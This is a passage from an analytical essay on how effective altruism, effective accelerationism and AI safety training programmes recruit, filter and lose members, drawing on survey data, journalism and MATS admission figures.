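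The lowest retention estimate relied on email addresses. Of the people who took the EA Survey in 2015 and gave an address, 16 per cent used the same one in the 2017 survey and 15 per cent in 2018. Even over a single year, this method traced only 27 per cent of the 2017 respondents. Hurford put most weight on a third method, which compares the number of people who answered an early survey with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by the year of that survey. This gave a retention rate of about 60 per cent, though people who had joined early but skipped the early surveys could hide some of the losses.

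Respondents who can't be traced may have changed email address, or may like EA but be tired of its surveys, so they haven't necessarily left. In 2021, CEA tried to trace 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for EA organisations. It searched for their email addresses among people who had used its programmes or forum, or donated through its funds, in 2021, and found no match for 39. A member of staff then looked up those 39 by hand. Sixteen were still in the same job, five had found another one in EA, and eight were known to be still involved. Three had never been employees, and one could not be found. The other six seemed to have left. They made up under 5 per cent of the original group, whereas the email search alone would have implied that 30 per cent had left.

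Those 129 people were unusually committed. *More empirical data on value drift*, a review that included several unpublished estimates, also concluded that drop-out was lower among highly engaged people than earlier figures had suggested. It counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work the community considers high-impact, so it would not count someone who left the EA community because they disliked its culture but still does alignment research.

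*Retention in EA* compared EA with rough retention figures for vegetarians, young people at Southern Baptist megachurches and the Freedom Summer volunteers. Its best guess was that EA keeps people slightly better than these groups did. None of these groups closely resembles EA, but the comparisons give no reason to think that EA drives people out at an exceptional rate.

### Why they go

Hurford guessed that most reasons for leaving are mundane, such as graduating, moving, having children or finding another interest. He had been a keen member of the atheist movement around 2010 and drifted away. People who lost interest in EA but still answered the 2019 EA Survey gave similar reasons: 18 per cent had become too busy, 12 per cent disagreed with the movement's choice of causes, and 10 per cent felt they had little more to gain from it.

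About 27 per cent of respondents knew someone who had disengaged from EA. Asked why the person had left, 31 per cent of these respondents cited a lack of interest in the ideas and 30 per cent cited bad experiences with other effective altruists. A quarter cited a lack of friends or community interested in EA, and 21 per cent a change in life circumstances. When the person who left had been highly engaged, respondents were less likely to cite a lack of interest in the ideas and more likely to cite bad experiences or a change in circumstances.

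The two sets of answers raise the same problem as the Three Mile Island interviews, in which residents may have said they were too busy when the real reason was distaste. A friend may know about a quarrel that the person leaving would rather not mention. But friends can also misjudge, and people probably remember a dramatic exit better than a gradual one. In interviews on retention among the heavily engaged, 11 people mentioned being unable to find a way to contribute, and 9 mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict. The second figure combines three reasons, so we can't tell how much was culture and how much was belief.

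### After the collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors and best-known members. That December, a post on the EA Forum suggested that the movement was probably going through evaporative cooling.

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, based on a survey from the same month, reported that about half of respondents had developed concerns about the community and its norms, or about its leaders and central organisations. Satisfaction fell by a small but statistically significant amount. On a scale from 1 to 10, it averaged 7.26 in 2020 and about 7.0 among people who answered the 2022 survey after the crash. It was 6.8 in a smaller survey of 398 people a year later, and had recovered to 7.1 by the 2024 EA Survey.

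Evaporative cooling could explain that recovery if the unhappiest members left, raising average satisfaction even though no one became happier. The 2024 survey had about 40 per cent fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, which is consistent with such departures, but the number could also have fallen because members had calmed down and lost interest in filling out surveys.

The follow-up survey comes closer to separating the two. Some of its respondents could be matched with their own answers from just after the crash, when their satisfaction averaged 7.4, compared with 7.0 for everyone who answered at that time. The matched respondents were therefore already more satisfied, as the first bracket of the equation requires. But the survey reached many of them by emailing people who had agreed to further surveys, and such people probably like the community more anyway. The matched respondents'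 satisfaction fell by about 0.4 points over the year, so those who stayed did not become more fervent.

In 2024, members who had joined before 2010 reported an average satisfaction of 6.3, compared with 7.6 for those who had joined that year. This also counts against the idea that dissatisfied people simply leave. If they did, the longest-serving members should be the most satisfied, because the dissatisfied among them have had the most time to leave. Newcomers' satisfaction may partly reflect early enthusiasm, but many dissatisfied long-term members have evidently stayed.

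Many people changed their involvement without leaving. In the follow-up survey, 39 per cent had become less engaged over the past year and 29 per cent had become more engaged. Almost a third had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas. Only 7 per cent had left its online spaces, and only 4 per cent had stopped working on EA projects. The last two figures are probably too low, because people who had left altogether were unlikely to be in the sample.

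Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 22 per cent named the choice of causes, and 16 per cent specifically objected to too much attention to AI, other existential risks or the long-term future. Fewer (13 per cent) called FTX a very important reason. In 2022, respondents who favoured long-term causes over near-term ones were more likely to expect to remain in EA (a correlation of 0.29). If everyone had acted on those expectations, EA would have become more uniformly focused on AI and the far future. In 2024, people's expectations of staying hardly varied with how much priority they gave to AI risk. The objectors may have left or accepted the focus on AI by then, and the answers to the two surveys were also analysed differently.

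### Did the left or the right leave?

The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing, as opposed to centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader of the results suspected that leftists had quit over the scandals. To check, the survey's analysts looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. They could not trace 77 per cent of those on the left, 73 per cent of those on the centre-left and 74 per cent of those in the centre. The figures were higher for the centre-right (85 per cent) and the right (83 per cent).

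Those last two groups contained only 61 and 18 people. If they had gone missing at the same rate as the left and centre, about 59 of the 79 would have been untraceable. The actual number was 67, and chance alone could almost account for the eight extra people. The analysts saw few reasons, other than leaving EA, why one political camp would be less willing to retake a survey or to give the same address, but a conservative could easily like EA and still not want to fill in its surveys.

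The published counts also allow a version of the earlier calculation. Of the people who placed themselves on the left, centre-left or centre in 2022, 44 per cent chose "left". Among those the analysts could trace, the share was 40 per cent in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2024. So about 4 points of the fall came from people disappearing and nearly 12 from people who stayed and changed their answer, usually from left to centre-left. Someone who saw only the two yearly totals could have mistaken the fall for people on the left leaving.

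### Misconduct, and lives that overlap

In 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to EA said they had experienced misconduct in the community, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, and that they partly blamed the movement's culture. One of them, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, said that three times in a year men at informal EA gatherings had tried to persuade her to join a polycule, a network of people in linked romantic relationships, and had shamed or pressured her when she declined. She had written on the EA Forum in November 2022 that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most access to money and opportunities. One commenter called her post bigoted against polyamorous people, and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

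Bloomberg published accounts from the rationalist community that March. One woman said that when she asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher, whom she accused of sexual misconduct against her and reported to the San Francisco police.

These individual allegations cannot show whether misconduct is more common here than among other young professionals, but they do suggest why it might drive out more members of this community. One of the women who spoke to TIME later blamed the Bay Area's shared houses, where much professional networking happens without a human resources department. In an ordinary job, someone harassed by a colleague can go home to other people. If the man is also a housemate's partner and a friend of the person who assesses her grant, avoiding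 him may mean giving up her home and her career prospects. She could leave while still believing every argument about AI, so this would be a cultural filter in the strict sense.

Deep involvement in EA seems to make both benefit and harm to mental health more likely. In 2024, 40 per cent of highly engaged respondents said that EA had improved their mental health and 18 per cent said that it had harmed it, compared with 33 and 9 per cent of less engaged respondents.

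*Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* (December 2023) introduced a harassment survey that the EA Survey's analysts ran at CEA's request. In the satisfaction survey that ran alongside it, 3 per cent of those who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction called scandals involving harassment very important. For another category, which covered diversity, racism, sexism and the community's response to them, 19 per cent called it very important and 38 per cent mentioned it at some level of importance. None of these figures includes women who had already left the community.

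### Do women leave sooner?

Either better recruitment or the loss of women who joined earlier could explain why, in the 2024 EA Survey, recent intakes contained more women than older ones. For any year's intake,

men per woman now = men per woman at entry × (share of men who stayed ÷ share of women who stayed).

A single survey cannot distinguish a gender imbalance that existed when people joined from one that grew because women left at a higher rate. If a group began with 2 men per woman and kept 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, it would now have about 2.7 men per woman. A group that began with 2.7 men per woman and lost both at the same rate would have the same ratio today.

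In EA surveys, women's share of respondents rose from 22 per cent in 2014 to 30 per cent in 2018, as one would expect if recruitment was becoming more even. It has since fluctuated without rising further, and was 26 per cent in 2024. If each new intake contained a larger share of women than the last, and women stayed as long as men, the overall share should have kept rising as newcomers replaced older members. Its failure to rise makes it more likely that EA has been losing women faster than men, although changes in where the survey was advertised could also have held the figure down.

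Members' own reports are weak evidence of the same pattern. In 2024, men rated their satisfaction at 7.2 on average, and everyone else rated theirs at 6.9. Men also thought they were slightly more likely to still be involved in three years, at 5.6 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Both gaps remained after the analysts controlled for engagement and other differences. But people often misjudge such things, and a 0.2-point gap would not by itself raise the ratio of men to women from 2 to 2.7.

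The surveys already record respondents' gender and the year they got involved, which is most of what a better test would need. An analyst could take everyone who says they joined in 2018 and compare their ratio of men to women across the 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024 surveys. A steady rise in that ratio would suggest that the women were leaving sooner than the men.

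## How does accelerationist culture choose its members?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) has no counterpart to the EA Survey, so nobody could run such a test on it. Claims about who joined rest on what journalists, critics and the founders happened to notice. Their accounts describe well how people entered the movement and what they liked about it, but contain much less about people who wanted faster AI and stayed away.

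### From an audio room to a nightclub

E/acc began with a handful of people talking on Twitter. In the 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, bayeslord remembered rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, when few parents of small children can take part. On 31 May and 1 June 2022, three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, and one of them published a newsletter defining it. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* followed in July and ended by inviting readers to follow them on Twitter, where they often hosted live discussions.

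Bayeslord said that the label then went viral, but Know Your Meme reports that three tweets about e/acc from 2022 had each collected only about 200 likes several months later. The movement became much better known in 2023, when prominent investors took it up.

Andreessen's own entry was easy. In the transcribed conversation, he said he wasn't sure whether he was a full effective accelerationist and asked the founders to tell him. He argued that society needs more technology and growth and should pursue both as hard as possible. "Is that e/acc?" he asked, and Jezos replied, "Nailed it." The Alignment Forum, by contrast, had turned down a published interpretability researcher.

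Most people could join without asking anyone, by adding "e/acc" to a display name or profile. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés noticed the label on many well-known Silicon Valley accounts, but on many more belonging to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to associate themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan.

By autumn 2023 the movement was also meeting in person. In *The Automation Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose described a party that November in a San Francisco nightclub, where hundreds of people danced to a set by the musician Grimes near a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". The crowd was mostly young and mostly male. The movement's culture isn't needed to explain the male majority, since about three-quarters of AI professionals are men.

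Three weeks before the party, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, had invited everyone to join and promised that "the water is warm". He wrote that anyone with a positive attitude and a cheap laptop could contribute. He replaced endnotes with a list of "patron saints" whose work, he said, would turn the reader into a techno-optimist. The list began with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

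On 1 December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic. Forbes had matched details that Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon. A forensic expert then compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that Jezos was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos. Forbes argued that Jezos's growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest.

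Roose thought e/acc lost some mystique but little enthusiasm when Jezos was unmasked. The exposure could have frightened people off, because a pseudonym can let an engineer mock her industry's caution without risking her job. Baker-White put Jezos's following at 50,000, and Santiago Cortés, writing shortly afterwards, put it at 67,100. If both counts were up to date, the exposure brought him about a third more followers, although some must have been curious onlookers.

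### What the style attracted

The founders kept their ideas vague, and bayeslord thought this had helped. He said he and Jezos were busy and didn't want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" to defend every point. They put out a few principles and trusted that the right people would recognise them, which also gave critics less to attack. He called this unintentional. But Verdon told Forbes that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to "engineer it to be viral".

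The two founders also disagreed about how the label affected people. Bayeslord believed many people already held the ideas and only lacked a name for them. Jezos said he set out to design a culture that would make people build technology faster. If bayeslord was right, e/acc mostly gathered people who already agreed (selection), whereas Jezos hoped the culture would change people (socialisation). There is no record of what members thought before they joined, so neither account can be checked.

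Effective accelerationism (e/acc) was vague enough that people with quite different views could share the label. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoots by the end of 2023. In an informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right, while respondents to the EA Survey lean left by nearly 16 to 1. Twitter polls are easy to skew, and this one came before technology investors rallied to Donald Trump in 2024, but the gap is so large that polling error probably doesn't explain all of it. A movement whose members need to agree on little beyond speed and whom they oppose can plausibly include a wider range of politics than one with a detailed account of what a good person should do.

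Irony made the label even easier to adopt. Jezos admitted his launch tweet was a bit of a "shitpost", and bayeslord called the name a joke. Someone whose colleagues disliked the label could say she had been joking too. Disapproval from parents and friends can hold back even a convinced sympathiser, but they have less to object to in a joke. Irony also makes members hard to count, because outsiders can't tell believers from people enjoying the joke.

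In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, one adherent explains that he had been looking for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had found none so far. That explanation would sound odd coming from a new alignment researcher. The adherent was already a libertarian, and e/acc reminded him of the mailing lists of the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, so he was applying a new label to the kind of people he had associated with for years.

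Other people wanted relief from gloom. Roose quotes Verdon as saying that many of his friends worked on powerful technologies and got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". In the transcribed conversation, Verdon partly blamed LessWrong, saying that talented people had read too much of it and despaired of the future. The investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc on his podcast as a cultural counterforce to "doomer" movements that sow distrust of technology.

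This appeal could attract people regardless of what they thought of the arguments. Two engineers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, and one might join e/acc because she felt better in its company. No one knows how many people joined for this reason. Verdon was describing his own friends, but a minority of effective altruists have also reported that their movement harmed their mental health, so the problem he described may be real.

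Verdon's remedy was "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He told engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy at big technology companies that they could quit and start a company. Andreessen wrote of the "Hero's Journey", of conquering dragons and bringing home the spoils. He also gave founders an economic reason to feel virtuous. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he wrote that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value it produces and society gets the rest. He concluded that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Effective altruists may ask a well-paid engineer to give away a tenth of her income or change careers. By Andreessen's arithmetic, she does more good than that by going to work. This assumes that her product is typical of those Nordhaus studied and does no great harm, and the two movements disagree about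 whether AI will do great harm.

Praise for builders also implied that everyone else ranked lower. In the audio room, a participant called Amjad asked whether anyone could name a single rationalist who had made something useful. Bayeslord offered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction that had brought many people to LessWrong, and the others took it as a joke. A policy analyst or philosopher who wanted faster AI might have wondered how the group would see her. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, observed that the people most attached to e/acc tied their identities closely to being builders or founders.

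### Insults and the people they put off

The movement's insults marked who was outside it. A "decel" wanted to slow technology down, a "doomer" expected AI to end in disaster, and a "safetycel" put safety first. Ruby Justice Thelot, a lecturer in design and media theory, said that labels like e/acc let people in technology say they are doing something good and have "a common enemy". Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but his list of those ideas included "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". These are also the names of jobs at technology companies, so someone who held one of them would have found her own profession on the list even if she broadly agreed with him.

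The tone hardened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company". This threat of exclusion made it riskier, at least online, to voice a worry about AI that both founders, in calmer moments, considered legitimate. The division seems to have been weaker in person, since Jezos said in 2023 that effective altruists and accelerationists went to some of the same parties and got along fine.

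A few people with some sympathy for faster progress objected to the style, though it is hard to establish whether the insults kept sympathisers away. Grimes, who later played at the San Francisco party, warned the founders in an audio room that they were "freaking people out". The columnist Ezra Klein, who wants government to build more and faster, complained in 2023 about the wider circle of such technologists, saying that treating so much of society with contempt "will turn people against the politics and policies of growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

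People like Klein could also join another movement that wanted faster innovation. It grew from a 2019 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. Its members wrote about housing, energy and research funding in the language of economists. Two people who both wanted faster technology could therefore end up in different movements because one liked memes and the other liked policy papers. That would be a cultural filter between neighbouring groups, and it would leave e/acc with fewer members without reducing support for faster technology.

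### Easy to join, easy to leave

Newcomers to AI safety face reading lists and vetting, so joining takes far more effort than joining e/acc did. Suppose 1,000 people like a movement's ideas, but 700 would give it no more than an hour, 250 a weekend, and 50 a year. A movement that people can join just by adopting a label could attract all 1,000. One that requires a weekend of reading could attract at most 300, and one that requires a year of study at most 50.

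Suppose the label becomes embarrassing, and keeping it becomes about as much of a burden as a day's work. The movement that takes no effort to join loses the 700 people who would give it only an hour, so it shrinks by 70 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about the ideas. The other two groups lose nobody. On this reasoning, e/acc should have grown faster than AI safety, attracted less committed members, and shrunk more readily.

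Research on religious groups gives this some support. In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict churches are strong because their demands screen out half-hearted members. But in 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared nineteenth-century American communes and found that greater demands on members were associated with longer survival only among religious communes. E/acc's founders liked to talk about the will of the universe, but the movement and its rivals are probably closer to the secular communes. Strictness alone may therefore not explain why AI safety has lasted.

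Paid work is a more likely explanation. Donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, and a convinced newcomer can look for a grant, fellowship or job labeled "AI safety". A LessWrong user trying to explain e/acc's decline pointed out that its members had nothing distinctive to do except post on Twitter. Verdon would have answered that they should build companies. But a founder can build an AI company without calling herself an effective accelerationist, and running it leaves her less time for audio rooms.

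The prediction about size is difficult to check. Baker-White wrote that several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun to align with e/acc, and Roose saw hundreds of people at one party, some of whom may not have been members. Jezos's tens of thousands of followers included journalists and opponents. The reporting doesn't show that e/acc ever had as many regular participants as EA.

### Did the platform do some of the choosing?

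E/acc grew mostly on Twitter, so what the platform showed its users affected who heard of the movement. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the platform's algorithm amplified the intensity of his Beff Jezos persona. If so, the algorithm promoted a tone that some sympathisers disliked.

The most relevant recent measurement concerns a different argument on the same platform, now called X. In May 2026 Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, compared posts about AI and jobs from two sets of ten accounts. One set consisted of executives, investors and AI researchers who stressed opportunity, and the other of journalists, critics and advocates who stressed the harm to workers. Each post's score was

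A = likes + 2 × reposts + 1.5 × quotes.

In 96 posts from these accounts, the owners' side scored 3.1 times as high on average. In a larger set of 763 posts, which also included some found by keyword, it scored 4.2 times as high. Posts found only by keyword showed no significant difference, and neither did 647 Reddit posts, where the two sides scored almost the same.

These ratios don't show that X favours the owners' side. In the set of 96 posts, that side had 9.3 times as many followers on average, and people with more followers get more likes. Bose corrected for this by dividing each score by the natural logarithm of the account's followers, which still left a ratio of 2.7. But the logarithm of 6.75 million is only about 17 per cent larger than that of 725,000, so this correction barely adjusts for a ninefold advantage. Dividing by the number of followers itself would reverse the result,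 with the workers' side scoring about three times as high per follower. That would overcorrect, because large accounts usually get fewer reactions per follower. When Bose used a regression to control for followers, the difference between the sides narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Judging by the follower figures, those 96 posts also seem to have come from only three people. The average follower count on the workers' side is exactly 725,000, the figure Bose gives for one writer, Trung Phan. The average on the other side is exactly what 49 posts by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 by Altman would produce. Comparing two of the most famous executives in technology with one writer reveals little about how X treats two kinds of opinion.

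Bose's study reveals even less about e/acc. Bose studied layoffs, collected the posts in a single week four years after the movement began, and measured reactions, not recruitment. Garry Tan was among the ten accounts on the owners' side, but by this arithmetic none of the 96 posts was his. A randomised experiment published in 2022, which Bose cites, is better evidence that the platform was not neutral. It found that Twitter's personalised timeline amplified right-leaning politics in six of the seven countries studied. That might have helped a movement hostile to regulation, but it would not explain why so many effective accelerationists in the Twitter poll placed themselves on the left.

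### The movement in late 2026

A 2026 essay on LessWrong declared e/acc mostly dead. It placed the movement's peak in the summer of 2024 and said that Twitter users and technology podcasters now hardly mentioned it. The essay attributed the decline to the spread of the belief that AI would change everything. Holding that belief had once set people apart, but the e/acc label stopped conferring distinction when everyone came to share it. Another LessWrong user reported that London's large e/acc meetups had ended, though smaller ones continued under other names.

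These impressions come from LessWrong, where many of e/acc's opponents gather, so they need checking against what accelerationists say and do. One adherent replied on the site that he knew many e/acc people on X who didn't always use the name. Verdon was still defending the movement in public on 4 March 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at Frontier Tower in San Francisco. Inner Cartography's *Fear & Loathing in the Acceleration Lane* (2026) records the event. Buterin argued for "d/acc", a rival version that favours defensive and decentralised technologies. But Verdon's prominence doesn't prove that e/acc has a following, because journalists and event organisers who want an opponent for AI safety will keep inviting him. A count of X profiles containing "e/acc" in each year since 2022 would be much better evidence.

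Some people involved have moved into companies and politics. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reported that Extropic had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running AI models. Jim O'Neill, an investor whom The New Atlantis had named as interested in e/acc, became deputy secretary of the US health department in 2025. That year Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI laws and launched with more than $100 million. None of this shows that e/acc chose these people or gave them their influence. Andreessen was a famous investor long before he met Jezos, and O'Neill had already worked in government.

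Political access did not get accelerationists everything they wanted. The title of 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies "decel", the movement's favourite insult, to the president technology leaders had supported. The word had evidently spread well beyond the people who coined it.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, a critical essay from September, Maréchal (2026) argues that the beliefs behind the rush to superintelligence are no longer confined to the fringes of the technology industry. Her main example is SpaceX, which told investors before its stock market listing in June that superintelligence was close. This suggests that e/acc's central aim has become ordinary business even though the name has faded. An engineer who wants AI to advance quickly can now join a large company without learning e/acc slang such as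 "decel", so the movement's jokes and insults probably filter far fewer people than they did in 2023.

Private group chats and investors' networks may have taken over some of the choosing. Roose mentions group chats among the places where early members bonded, and a chat could be a much stricter filter than a public audio room because someone inside has to add each newcomer. Investors are stricter still, since they back only a small share of the founders who approach them. But there is no good evidence that either now selects accelerationists by their culture. Andreessen and Tan liked the "e/acc" label, which gave ambitious founders a reason to use it, but nobody has compared how founders with and without it in their profiles fared at raising money.

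## How do training programmes, employers and funders choose people?

Selection is easier to study in AI safety than among accelerationists, because many newcomers to AI safety apply to the same few programmes and some of those programmes publish figures. A common route begins with an introductory course, often from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and advice from 80,000 Hours. Newcomers then do a fellowship, usually a few months of research under a mentor, before looking for a grant to work on their own or a job at a non-profit or an AI company.

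Completing one selective programme does not guarantee a place in another. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) describes finishing a highly selective pre-university fellowship and expecting to progress fairly easily, then spending six months applying to other fellowships without success.

### 2,203 applicants for 126 places

Admission to the MATS research fellowship is the best-documented step. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 5.7 per cent of applicants for summer 2026 received an offer.

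| Stage | What decides | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Application | | 2,203 |
| First screen | A language model checks background, experience and motivation against a minimum standard | 1,991 |
| Scoring | A language model grades skills from the applicant's materials | 804 |
| Mentors' first look | Mentors read applications and references, and invite some people to a work test or interview | 519 |
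| Ranking | Mentors list the people they would take | 189 |
| Offer | Top-ranked applicants get places and the rest join a waiting list | 126 |

The biggest cut came at the scoring stage, which removed 1,187 people before any mentor could come to like an applicant. Mentors, who would have to work with whomever they chose, then turned away 615.

For the largest track, which runs experiments on AI models, the score is

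score = 0.50 × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*,

where *R* is research skill, *T* is technical ability (mostly engineering, with some mathematics) and *S* is soft skills. MATS multiplies *R* by 1 if the applicant's experience closely matches the research on offer, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants would each earn 80 out of 100 on everything. The one with closely matching experience scores 80, and the one from a distant field scores 64. That may be sensible, since relevant experience is useful, but people who already know the field can get such experience more easily and know how to describe it.

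A coding test used by MATS seems to have been a poor guide to how well fellows would do. MATS found in three cohorts that the test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The evidence against the test is weaker because selection had already favoured good coders, so fellows' scores varied less than those of all applicants. Conviction likewise varied little among McAdam's Freedom Summer applicants.

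Getting into MATS has become much harder. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to a comment from inside the programme, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of fellows who apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months receive one, and that 75 per cent of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But MATS picks people who were already likely to find such work, so we can't tell how much the fellowship contributed without knowing how many rejected applicants also ended up in the field.

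### Who vouches for you

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they wanted. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to praise from a trusted colleague who had. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Employers said the reason was a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little guidance and try hard to avoid a bad hire. Altair's remark that it is much easier to take on someone he knows fits this account. The interviews yielded impressions rather than counts. MATS also has some interest in the conclusion, since its mentors supply the kind of reference that employers said they trusted.

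References can help employers judge skill, but they also favour applicants who know the right people. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of everyone else. The gap probably overstates the effect of the references themselves, because applicants with a referee in AI safety are also likely to have more relevant experience. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 had no such referee, so contacts inside the field were not a condition of entry.

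It is less clear whether these references identify better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covered 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.31 to the other 54. Mentors rated fellows on their knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission as well as their research, so part of this small gap may come from giving insiders credit for being insiders. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, information about the referee added nothing to predictions based on the reviewers' scores.

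Unlike MATS, a non-profit with six staff that hires a friend of a friend doesn't use scoring rules or keep records, and it may depend much more on whom its staff know.

### Hiring people who share the mission

MATS also checks whether applicants see the dangers of AI roughly as it does. It asks them to put a list of AI risks in order, then scores how closely their order matches its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 3.8 per cent of the applicants who scored in the lowest fifth and 15.1 per cent of those who scored in the highest. Most of that gap arose before mentors saw the applications.

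The question that asks applicants to rank risks could act as a cultural filter, although choosing people because they agree is not in itself one. Someone who has spent a year on LessWrong may know the expected answer, while an equally worried engineer who has thought about the problem alone may rank the risks differently.

EA organisations have long looked for people who are "value-aligned", and the best-known objection comes from Carla Zoe Cremer (2020), in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*. She first explains that the preference is attractive because effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, and people who already agree can get on with the work without debating methods. But people who agree about goals tend to share many other assumptions, such as a faith in technical fixes, which nobody in the group then examines.

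Cremer thought the movement's habits made this worse. Its members admired intelligence so much that anyone who questioned a leader risked looking slow. The same people moved between the organisations that gave grants and the ones that received them. Cremer therefore expected leaders to keep funding and hiring people who thought like them. Others would leave or never apply, and fewer and fewer people would remain to point out mistakes.

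She searched the writings of EA organisations for a definition of "value-aligned" but could not find a concise one. Her impression was that people qualified by adopting enough of the community's norms, which could include its diet and memes as well as its methods. *What actually is "value-alignment"?* similarly complains that effective altruists who use the term rarely mean just a dedication to doing good.

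Cremer's numbers fit her argument but do not prove it. In the 2019 EA Survey, 81 per cent of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results, compared with 23 per cent of philosophers in a separate survey. A movement devoted to doing the most good would attract consequentialists however it hired, so the gap could reflect who finds EA appealing. The rest of her evidence came from five years' experience of EA, and she asked for better data. Some early readers told her that the problems she described were why certain people had left or "never quite dared to enter". Those people may be the sympathisers whom a cultural filter excludes, but she could not say how many there were.

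Cremer conceded that a team would not get much done if it had to keep defending the scientific method to its own members. She also quoted a worry at the Centre for Effective Altruism about "dilution", in which less committed newcomers come to dominate the movement and draw it away from the most important problems. One commenter replied that people concerned with humanity's long-term future are more like an interest group, which can reasonably recruit its own supporters, than a government, which should represent everyone.

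The shortage of supervisors strengthens this reply, since a recruit who already understands why a problem matters needs less of a senior researcher's time. AI safety also has a particular reason to protect its mission, because an engineer who learns to study advanced models can use the same skills to make them more powerful. A fellowship whose graduates mostly did that would be doing harm by its own standards.

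These are good reasons to ask whether an applicant cares about the danger, but poor reasons to ask whether she is an effective altruist. Leaders of effective altruism (EA) seem to accept this distinction. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders. Of several statements about AI safety, they agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into EA.

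### How "fit" slides into friendship

An employer who means to hire for shared goals can end up hiring for shared tastes. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) documented this at leading American investment banks, law firms and consultancies. Between 2006 and 2008, Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and had some of them judge invented résumés. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department. The firm did not let her sit in on interviews, but she questioned interviewers afterwards and watched them argue over whom to hire.

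More than half of the evaluators said "fit" was their most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. About four in five used some form of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. Blake, one of the invented applicants, rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected him for those sports. A manager at a more genteel bank picked him and thought his lacrosse would help him get along with people on the trading floor.

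Rivera's evaluators mostly judged fit by how candidates spent their free time. She distinguishes this from the fit that some management scholars recommend, which concerns how people like to work, for instance alone or in a team. Matching people on working preferences can make them happier in their jobs, better at them and less likely to leave. In AI safety, concern about the technology is like a work value, while a fondness for the right blogs is more like a hobby such as lacrosse. The reply to Cremer defends only the first as a hiring criterion.

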